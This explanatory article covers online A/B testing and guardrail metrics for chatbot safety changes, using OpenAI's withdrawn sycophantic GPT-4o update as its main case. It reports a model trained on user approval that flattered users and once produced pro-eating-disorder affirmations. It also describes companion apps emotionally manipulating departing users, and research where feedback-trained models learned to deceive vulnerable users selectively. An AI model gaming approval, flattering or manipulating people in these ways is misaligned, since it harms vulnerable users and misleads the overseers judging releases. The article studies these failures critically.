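# Using guardrail metrics from online experiments to decide on safety changes in chatbots

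## What is an online experiment on a chatbot, and what is a guardrail metric?

In an online experiment, also called an A/B test, a company randomly assigns live users to two versions of a product and measures what happens in each group. The control group keeps the current version, while the treatment group gets a changed one. Kohavi, Tang and Xu, in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), list more than a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Netflix, that run thousands to tens of thousands of these experiments a year.

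Companies that run chatbots use the same method to decide whether to release a new model or feature to everyone. Some of the changes they test are safety changes, which tighten or loosen the limits placed on the chatbot for safety reasons. A model update that shifts these limits counts as a safety change even if it was made for another purpose. To judge a safety change, a company needs a measure of the improvement it hopes for and at least one guardrail metric, a measure that must not worsen by more than a set amount if the change is to ship.

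### Random assignment and the estimated effect

Software usually assigns users to groups by running each account's identifier through a hash function, which turns it into an effectively random number that determines the group. Each person therefore gets the same version on every visit, and one user's group doesn't help predict another's. Because the assignment is effectively random, the two groups are similar on average in age, mood, habits and everything else, and news events and seasons affect both alike. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the change caused the difference.

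Telemetry, the usage data that a service logs automatically, cannot establish cause and effect without random assignment. Kohavi and colleagues give an example from Microsoft's Office 365, where subscribers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel. This is because heavy users run into more errors and also have more reason to keep paying. Similarly, if a chatbot company found that people who often meet refusals stay longer than people who never do, it could wrongly conclude that refusals make people stay.

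The estimated effect is a difference in means, the treatment group's average on some measure minus the control group's. Take a made-up test with 100,000 users in each group, in which 40.0% of the control group and 40.5% of the treatment group come back the next day. The estimated effect is +0.5 percentage points. A different random split of the same users would have given a slightly different number, and the standard error describes how much such estimates vary:

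SE = √(s²_T / n_T + s²_C / n_C)

Here n is the number of users in a group and s² is the variance of the measure within that group. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p, the variance is p(1 − p). In the example, the standard error is 0.22 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about 0.07 to 0.93 points. If the company repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect. Analysts call a result statistically significant at the 5% level when this interval excludes zero, as it does here.

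Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose the true effect is half a point. With 100,000 users per group, the test would detect it about 63% of the time. With 25,000 per group it would detect it about 20% of the time, and with 400,000 almost always. A small experiment that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the change had no effect, because it would probably miss an effect of this size.

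A larger treatment group gives an experiment more statistical power, but it also exposes more people to a change that may be bad. *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation*, from Microsoft's experimentation group, describes the usual compromise. A team tries the change on its own staff or on beta users, then on 1% of general traffic, then on 5% and 10%, and recomputes the metrics at each step. The early steps can catch a gross failure but are unlikely to catch a subtle one.

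### Success, guardrail and data-quality metrics

A team at Microsoft may compute hundreds of metrics for one experiment but use only a handful to decide whether to ship. In *A Dirty Dozen*, Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) sort the metrics by role. Success metrics, which they call the overall evaluation criteria, measure whether the change achieved its purpose. Guardrail metrics are not clear signs of success, but the team does not want the change to harm them significantly. The paper's example is web page load time. Almost any new feature slows a page a little. The team accepts this but generally does not allow a large slowdown.

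An experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, shows how guardrail metrics are used in online experiments. In 2012 a developer tested longer headlines on advertisements, and revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. Kohavi and colleagues stress that the revenue gain was not enough by itself, since a search engine can always raise revenue for a while by filling its pages with ads. The change was worth keeping because revenue rose without a significant fall in the main measures of user experience.

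Before reading either kind of metric, analysts need to check data-quality metrics to confirm that the experiment ran properly. The most useful is the number of users in each group. If a company splits its users evenly at random and then counts 101,000 in one group and 99,000 in the other, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 experiments. Dmitriev and colleagues warn that such a mismatch usually means a selection bias bad enough to invalidate the results. On a chatbot, it might happen because a slow new filter makes the app time out before it logs the conversation, in which case the missing users would be the ones the filter affected.

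Sources differ somewhat on what counts as a guardrail metric. The textbook's chapter *Sample Ratio Mismatch and Other Trust-Related Guardrail Metrics* (2020) includes the head count as a "trust-related" guardrail, alongside the "organizational" ones that protect the business. Microsoft's team uses the term only for metrics of harm that a change might do, which is clearer.

Microsoft also advises teams to compute a core set of metrics, including guardrail metrics, for every experiment on a product, whatever feature is being tested. This matters for chatbots because an update meant to improve memory or tone can change how the model answers someone in distress.

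In writing about AI, "guardrail" more often means a limit on the model itself. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised "more guardrails to increase honesty and transparency". A content filter, which acts on a single conversation and may block a reply, is a guardrail in that sense. A guardrail metric is a number computed over many users and used to decide whether to release a change. A company can use both in one experiment, testing a new filter and watching a guardrail metric to find out what the filter makes worse.

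### Which safety changes can a company test?

OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, has made or tested safety changes of at least six kinds since late 2025:

- A retrained model. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, after work with more than 170 mental health experts, and put the reduction in replies that fell short of its standards at 65–80%.
- A different refusal threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a model, GPT-6 Astra, whose refusal boundary the company can make more conservative for users it has flagged as potentially high risk.
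- A filter on outputs. With an August 2026 update, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company applied an extra layer outside the model to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users.
- Routing to a safer model. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company had begun testing a system that switches sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, one message at a time.
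- Break reminders. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had added gentle prompts to pause during long sessions.
- Age-based limits. For users it knows or predicts to be under 18, OpenAI applies stricter rules on sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance and age-restricted goods, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests.)

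A company can also make each of these changes in reverse, for example by raising a filter's threshold or removing a reminder. A break reminder is one small change, so any effect found in an experiment can be attributed to it. But a retrained model usually combines many adjustments, so the experiment estimates their combined effect without showing which ones caused it.

### Why a safety change has two costs

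Suppose a chatbot has a self-harm filter that scores each draft reply for danger. If the score is above a threshold, the filter replaces the draft with a crisis line number and an offer to talk. The company is considering lowering the threshold. Suppose that in a million conversations, 1,000 have a draft that is an undesired response, meaning one that breaks the company's behaviour policy, and 20,000 touch on suicide but have a good draft. The people in those 20,000 might be nurses, novelists, bereaved parents, or someone describing a bad year that is now over.

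Suppose the current filter stops 600 of the 1,000 bad replies and wrongly blocks 200 of the 20,000 good ones, while the stricter filter stops 800 and wrongly blocks 1,000. The stricter filter halves the number of conversations with missed harm, from 400 to 200. But false refusals, where the chatbot turns down a request that the policy allows, rise from 200 to 1,000. That is four extra false refusals for each extra bad reply stopped. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad the missed replies were and on how a refusal affects the person who gets it, who may also be in distress. The company can't decide this from the counts alone, but it has to track both to see the tradeoff.

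Which measure is the guardrail depends on the direction of the change. For the stricter filter, the goal is fewer undesired responses and the guardrail is false refusals. If the company later loosens the filter, the two swap. In both cases, someone has to decide in advance how much the guardrail can worsen, which is the starting point of a non-inferiority test.

The hard cases lie between the two groups. Transluce, an independent evaluator, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. It reported in August 2026 that newer models had become much better with people in obvious crisis, but still sometimes handled creative writing and roleplay about suicide poorly. A filter also has to block some of those creative writing and roleplay conversations and allow others.

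In the example, if the stricter filter blocks everything the old one blocks, the two versions differ in only 1,000 conversations out of a million. The other 999,000 would obscure the difference in an ordinary comparison of averages. Microsoft addresses this problem with counterfactual logging. Here, the stricter filter would also run silently in the control group, blocking nothing extra but recording when it would have. Analysts could then compare the affected users with the control users who would have been affected. Microsoft's team devised this kind of analysis for features with the same problem, such as a weather box that most searchers never trigger.

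### The checks before a ChatGPT update

An online experiment is normally the last of several checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives the fullest public account of the sequence and describes four main kinds of check. OpenAI published it days after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users.

Offline evaluations run the candidate model on fixed sets of test conversations covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. They are easy to repeat, and developers can use them to compare two models closely on identical inputs. However, they can only reveal problems that someone thought to test for, and they don't show how users react.

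In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk to the model at length and judge whether it behaves as it should. They can notice that its tone is slightly off without having a metric for it. But their evidence is a few people's impressions, which are hard to weigh against quantitative results.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. In May 2025 they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. For potentially frontier models, it also tested for severe risks such as help with bioweapons, and used red teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave.

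OpenAI ran small A/B tests last, once a model had passed its safety checks and looked like an improvement. Of the four checks, only these tests involved ordinary users with their own problems. The measures OpenAI named were thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. These record whether people like or use the product but don't count undesired responses, so the experiment as described had success metrics and no safety guardrail.

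In the same document, OpenAI promised to treat personality, reliability and deception as possible grounds for blocking a launch, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes run an opt-in trial phase. It has described later changes piecemeal, mostly in system cards. By November 2025, it was using A/B tests to estimate how often undesired responses on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm occurred, according to its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). It cautioned that the error bars were wide because such responses were rare and the tests were small. In March 2026, OpenAI reported reviewing self-harm responses during online experiments for GPT-5.3 Instant. That May, it reported a similar review for GPT-5.5 Instant that also covered mental health and emotional reliance.

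In June 2026 OpenAI announced a further step between the fixed tests and the live ones, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company takes recent conversations, deletes the old model's last reply, has the candidate model write a new one, and counts the undesired responses. Across about 1.3 million conversations, its forecasts of how often bad behaviour would occur after launch were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. It also generates only one reply, to messages users wrote to an older model, so it gives little information about how people would respond to the new model over a long conversation.

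These checks can disagree. Before the August 2026 update, OpenAI tested its candidate, GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated conversations with deliberately difficult users. In these simulations, 9.9% of its replies on self-harm broke policy, compared with 3.3% for the model it was to replace. OpenAI observed no increase in the online experiment. Both results could be right, since the simulations concentrate on the worst conversations, which are very rare in live traffic. The experiment may also have had too little statistical power to detect an increase. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

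## What happened when user metrics decided a launch in April 2025?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o based on favourable results from an online experiment, even though some of the staff who had talked to the model had doubts. It later withdrew the update.

The two detailed accounts of the decision are OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May 2025 and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They agree on the main events but differ on some points that matter for judging the decision.

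### How OpenAI chose HH

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many versions of it for the April update, with slightly different training recipes. The company picked the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then ran A/B tests on them. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

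Daily and weekly return rates had become important measures at OpenAI by then. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that the company had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track usage. He recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product.

Before the full release, HH also went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member said that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going, and it validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

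OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the hands-on testing of this update did not explicitly flag it. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test results. The difference matters because a named fault is much easier to act on. If the team had named sycophancy, OpenAI could have delayed the launch long enough to write some test conversations and count the flattering replies.

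None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy at the time. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who tried the model had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

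### From release to rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on 24 April and completed it the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". Other replies were more dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, relays a Bloomberg report that a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

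OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with each conversation. It began a full rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

The complaints do not prove that the A/B test was wrong about the average user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the backlash to OpenAI's most vocal users, and the post-mortem does not report whether HH's return rate or ratings fell after launch. Most people may well have kept liking HH. But a model that most people like slightly more can still seriously harm a few, and that harm would barely change the average rating.

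### Training on the measure that decided the launch

OpenAI had also used user feedback to train HH. After its initial training, a chatbot model goes through reinforcement learning, in which its replies to prompts are scored and it is adjusted to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

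OpenAI tentatively believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. These included changes to how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In the employees' simpler account in the Times, the teams that examined HH found that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

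*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) suggests how this could happen. Lambert, who researches training from human feedback, infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, then used its predictions as a reward. Reinforcement learning raises such a reward in whatever way is easiest. Praising users is easier than giving them more useful answers, and it often earns a thumbs-up.

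The A/B test's measures of HH included thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback used to train it. The company therefore counted users' approval as a reason to ship a model it had trained to earn that approval.

The experiment was still valid. Random assignment meant that HH caused the rise in approval, and the test used new conversations, so the result was not just a quirk of the training data. But the rise was weak evidence that HH was a better assistant, because approval would probably have risen whether or not it was better.

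An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a team thinks an update has a 50% chance of making replies more useful. If the team hasn't trained the model on user approval, a useful update might win the A/B test 80% of the time and a useless one 10% of the time. After a win, the team should be 89% confident that the update is useful (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1)). If the team has trained the model on approval, those chances of winning might rise to 90% and 70%, and the team should be only 56% confident after a win (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7)). In both cases, the experiment could have millions of users and a tiny standard error.

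Daily return was a somewhat more independent measure, since OpenAI does not describe using it as a reward. But a chatbot that flatters people and tries to prolong conversations could also raise daily return.

Choosing among several candidates made the problem worse. If some flattered users more than others, the one with the highest approval would tend to be one of the more flattering ones, even if nobody wanted that.

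Lambert wrote that many respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose. Lambert disagreed, attributing the sycophancy to a training and evaluation error and saying that the people who train model behaviour at the leading labs were not thinking about user retention at all. That may be right about the trainers, but the product team was comparing candidates partly on how often users came back. A company can therefore select a model for retention even if none of its trainers are aiming for it.

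### The restored version was also sycophantic

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, the version it had released in late March. OpenAI said this gave users "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". GG was more balanced than HH, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained on X that the company's most recent updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that these updates included GG. They report that OpenAI did not go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding, and the company wanted to keep those gains.

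Signs of trouble had appeared in March, before HH, when Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI kept GPT-4o as the default until August, when it released GPT-5, a less validating model.

GG's faults show a weakness in using the last release as the baseline. If that release is already too sycophantic, a new version can be equally sycophantic, or even less so, and still be unacceptable.

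Small changes can also add up. Suppose 2.0% of a chatbot's conversations contain a harmfully sycophantic reply, and the company will ship any update that raises this rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Five updates in a row could each raise the rate by the full 0.2 points and pass, bringing it to 3.0%. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. To catch this kind of drift, a company also needs to compare each version with a fixed standard or a much older version.

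### What OpenAI promised

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company said it would change how it collected and used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This could help if people tire of flattery, but OpenAI would still be judging its models by users' approval.

In the post-mortem, OpenAI said it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, weighing numbers and qualitative judgments. It committed to blocking launches because of proxy measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would give spot checks more weight, improve its A/B experiments, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

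The commitment to block launches is the most important of these, because it would have reversed the April decision. It is also the hardest to check, because outsiders can see whether release notes appear but usually can't tell that a launch was blocked. OpenAI did not say how strong a tester's objection would have to be, who could overrule it, or whether it would publish such disagreements.

### Code Orange and the pressure to grow

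In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack described it to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

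Setting a growth target does not break a promise about launches, and OpenAI could have tried to meet it with faster replies or better search. But Turley's message described the safer model's reception as part of the problem, and an update like HH would have looked like progress towards the target. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the reporters that the company looks at whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. HH is a counterexample, because users returned to it more often and OpenAI still had to withdraw it.

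In early December, Altman responded to competition from Google by declaring a "code red" in a memo to staff. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he told them to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals included one-click feedback, the kind of data that had contributed to HH's sycophancy. One person who had worked on GPT-4o said relying on this feedback had given daily use "a 'wow' bump". According to the article, Altman thought the company had mitigated the worst effects and could now gain the benefits.

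OpenAI described the code red more blandly in public. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said it would push the rate of improvement "in focus areas within the models" (Fortune, 2025). Early in 2026, Altman told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month and that an updated chat model would ship that week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. These reports don't include what testers thought of the new models or whether anyone overruled them.

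### Did the promise hold?

Lawsuits and investigations in 2026 have raised the question without settling it. *Complaint* (2026), which the Florida Attorney General's Office filed on 1 June, alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. On sycophancy, the state relies on OpenAI's admission from April 2025, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

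Later that month, a coalition of state attorneys general opened an investigation. Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* reports that New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for information on how it maintains engagement and on sycophancy in its models. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). Internal launch records could show whether testers objected to later models and how the company responded.

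Eight states sued OpenAI in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states' complaints treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and build dependency. The states also allege that OpenAI rushed from one release to the next with too little safety testing. These are allegations, and evidence about GPT-4o in April 2025 cannot show whether OpenAI kept a promise it made the following month.

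The August 2026 release of GPT-5.6 Sol is a closer test, because OpenAI relied on the online experiment even though the model had done worse on self-harm in simulations. The simulations were proxy measurements, which OpenAI had said could block a launch even when A/B results looked good. But the 2026 experiment measured undesired responses, while the 2025 experiment on HH had mainly measured whether users liked the model. OpenAI therefore had better reason to trust the 2026 experiment, though that experiment may have had too little statistical power.

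## Why do engagement metrics misjudge safety changes?

HH did well in its A/B test partly because more users came back each day. But people may use a chatbot more because it helps them or because they find it hard to stop. Similarly, a safety change can reduce use by protecting people from a harmful habit or by refusing them help they should have had. Engagement metrics, which measure how much people use a product, can therefore look the same whether a change is good or bad for users.

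### Two changes with the same average

Suppose 99.5% of a chatbot's users chat for 10 minutes a day and the other 0.5% chat for 180 minutes, so mean use is 10.85 minutes. The company tests a safeguard for very long sessions. The safeguard cuts the heavy users' time to 60 minutes a day and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Mean use falls about 5.5%, to 10.25 minutes, and the whole fall comes from the people the safeguard was meant for.

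Suppose the company instead tests a badly tuned filter. It wrongly refuses requests in all kinds of conversations, and everyone chats about 5.5% less. Mean use again falls to 10.25 minutes, but this time the change has made the product worse for everyone without protecting anyone in particular.

A larger experiment, with 100,000 users in each group, would reduce the standard error to about 0.05 minutes. The company could then be certain that use had fallen, but it still would not know whether the fall was good or bad. If it had a rule that mean use must not drop by more than 2%, it would reject both the safeguard and the filter.

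Other summary metrics can also miss important changes. The median user's time distinguishes the safeguard, which leaves it at 10 minutes, from the filter, which lowers it to about 9.5. But the median would also stay at 10 minutes if an update doubled the heavy group's use to six hours a day. The daily return rate might not change under the safeguard, since someone who chats for one hour instead of three still comes back every day.

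### When people use more than they want

A company that sincerely wants to please its users can still misread their behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. They wrote about feeds of posts and videos, but their model also works for chat if each item is one exchange of messages.

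In the model, a user has two sets of preferences. An impulsive side reacts only to the latest item. A deliberate side looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the person really wants. Four quantities describe a session:

- v is the average value of an exchange while the user still has something to gain.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the chance, after each exchange, that the user still has something to gain by continuing.
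- p is the "moreishness" of the product, the chance that an exchange leads the user to continue on impulse.

A session starts with a useful phase, which lasts 1/(1 − q) exchanges on average, each with a net value of v − W. Once users have got what they came for, they may keep going on impulse. This lasts another p/(1 − p) exchanges on average, each of which costs them W in lost time. The expected session length T and the expected net value S are therefore:

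T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the user foresees this and doesn't open the app.

Raising either q or p makes sessions longer, but raising q makes the user better off and raising p makes them worse off. The table shows four invented chatbots, all with v = 3 and W = 1. False refusals make users of the useful chatbot give up sooner, which lowers q. The safeguard removes the impulse to continue, which lowers p.

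| Chatbot | q | p | Exchanges per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Useful, with false refusals | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Moreish, with a safeguard | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The false refusals and the safeguard both shorten the session from 10 exchanges to 5, but the false refusals halve the benefit users get from the session, while the safeguard doubles that benefit. A company that recorded only session length could not tell which change had happened.

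If the company instead made the moreish chatbot even more moreish, sessions would grow to 15 exchanges, and users would get no net benefit. If it went any further, they would quit, so the company would see steady growth and then a sudden loss of heavy users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises session length always leaves the user with a net value of zero.

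A product can also be too engaging without being moreish, if it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item. For example, a company might make a long series of instructional videos when one short video would do, or a chatbot might spread a simple answer over six messages.

The model fits chat imperfectly. It treats each item as independent of the last, but a chatbot's replies depend on what the user has said and can escalate over a conversation. It also assumes that the deliberate side judges the value of a visit correctly. If a chatbot has convinced someone that the neighbours are spying on them, that person may decide after careful thought to go back for more advice, and would probably say the time was well spent.

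### Does heavy use go with harm?

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT use and emotional well-being in 2025. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary use in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for emotional cues, such as affectionate language or requests for support. They also received 4,076 survey responses. Of these, 1,743 came from "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day, and the rest came from randomly selected voice users.

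The two groups gave similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. But emotional use varied widely among power users. Most rarely or never triggered a typical classifier, while a few triggered it in more than half their conversations. Phang and colleagues warn that effects on so few people "may not be noticeable when averaging or sampling across the whole platform".

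The other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days; 981 completed the trial. Each person was randomly assigned a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

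Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people chatted, so this is only a correlation. Someone going through a bad month might see friends less and talk to a chatbot more. Consistent with this, participants who socialised less at the start later used ChatGPT slightly more.

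The random assignment gives some reason to doubt that time spent is harmful in itself. People given the engaging voice chatted for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, 42% longer than the text group's 4.35 minutes. Yet at equal usage they reported less loneliness and less dependence than the text group, although these advantages faded with heavier use. Randomisation does not fully ensure that this comparison is fair, because the voice affected how long people chatted, and adjusting for time spent can therefore make the groups differ in other ways.

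The trial's heaviest participant averaged less than 28 minutes a day, far less than the 180-minute users in the earlier example. More than 60% of the people recruited did not finish, and the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. The two studies give a company good reason to look closely at its heaviest users, but they don't show that reducing those users' time would make them better off.

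### Harmful replies that users prefer

Experiments that randomly assign replies provide stronger evidence that users can prefer replies that are bad for them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with either a sycophantic version of GPT-4o or a non-sycophantic one. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told the sycophantic model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other model to treat them as the opposite.

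Participants who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They often described it as objective or fair.

If a company had run this study as an A/B test measuring ratings and return visits, the sycophantic model would probably have won. The harm appeared only because the researchers asked participants about the other person in the conflict, and no chatbot logs that information automatically.

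The paper acknowledges that its experiments had no neutral model. They compared the sycophantic model with one that disapproved of whatever the user had done, so participants may have preferred sycophancy partly because they disliked being scolded. Nobody independently judged who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

The other two experiments avoid that last problem. They used written dilemmas in which Reddit users had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. Participants imagined themselves as the writer and read one reply. Sycophantic replies raised their sense of being in the right by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other, and participants again rated those replies higher.

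Ratings from real conversations show a similar pattern, though without random assignment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. It looked for three kinds of potentially disempowering conversation, in which Claude might distort the user's beliefs, or the user might hand over moral judgments or important personal decisions. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations.

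The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received thumbs-up more often than average. But approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgments in ways that went against their own values. These users often expressed regret, for example about sending a message that Claude had written. When there were signs that users had come to believe something false, approval was still above average.

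This suggests that ratings can reveal harms users recognise but not harms that consist of being misled. The evidence is limited because each rating applied to a whole conversation, so users may have liked something else about it, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply.

Time spent can be a misleading metric even when users are annoyed. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and said goodbye 1,200 times across six apps. In 37% of cases, the app responded with emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting that it still had something to tell them.

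In experiments with 3,300 US adults, these tactics increased engagement after users said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. They also became more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, though the experiments measured only intentions, so it is less certain that people would actually quit. An A/B test that measured session length would have counted the tactics as an improvement.

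Training on users' reactions can make matters worse, as it probably did with HH. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate or deceive those users for approval. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. If a company read 100 random conversations with such a model, only about two would be with vulnerable users. These were simulations, so they show that this kind of training can produce selective manipulation, but not how common it is in commercial chatbots.

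### The case for engagement metrics

Return visits are still some evidence that a product is useful. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people may continue a session on impulse, but they open the app only if they expect to gain from it. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement is nearly optimal for users when nothing in the product strongly tempts them to keep going and everything in it is about equally valuable.

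Much everyday chatbot use may come close to this. In Anthropic's data, about 40% of conversations were about software development, and under 1% of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If programmers stop coming back after an update, the most likely explanation is that the chatbot has become worse at programming. It is much harder to say whether a drop in people returning for relationship advice is bad.

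Some adults also want a warm chatbot, and taking the warmth away can hurt them. De Freitas and colleagues are critical of companion apps, but they cite earlier research in which chatbots relieved loneliness. They also note that users of the companion app Replika reported something like grief when it removed erotic roleplay. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) uses posts from five online communities to study how people experience the loss of a companion chatbot when a company discontinues it. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who were already emotionally dependent on ChatGPT became less dependent with the engaging voice than with text.

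A fall in use after a company makes its chatbot colder may reflect a real loss to users. But users' grief isn't enough to judge whether the change was right, because it can be a sign that the relationship was valuable, that the user had become dependent, or both.

Another argument is that over-restriction drives people to less safe products. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, a stricter version would cut this to 5, and a rival product gives them in 100. If more than about 5% of the conversations moved to the rival, the total number of harmful replies would rise. The threshold would be lower if the people who left were those most at risk, which is plausible because they would encounter the new restrictions most often.

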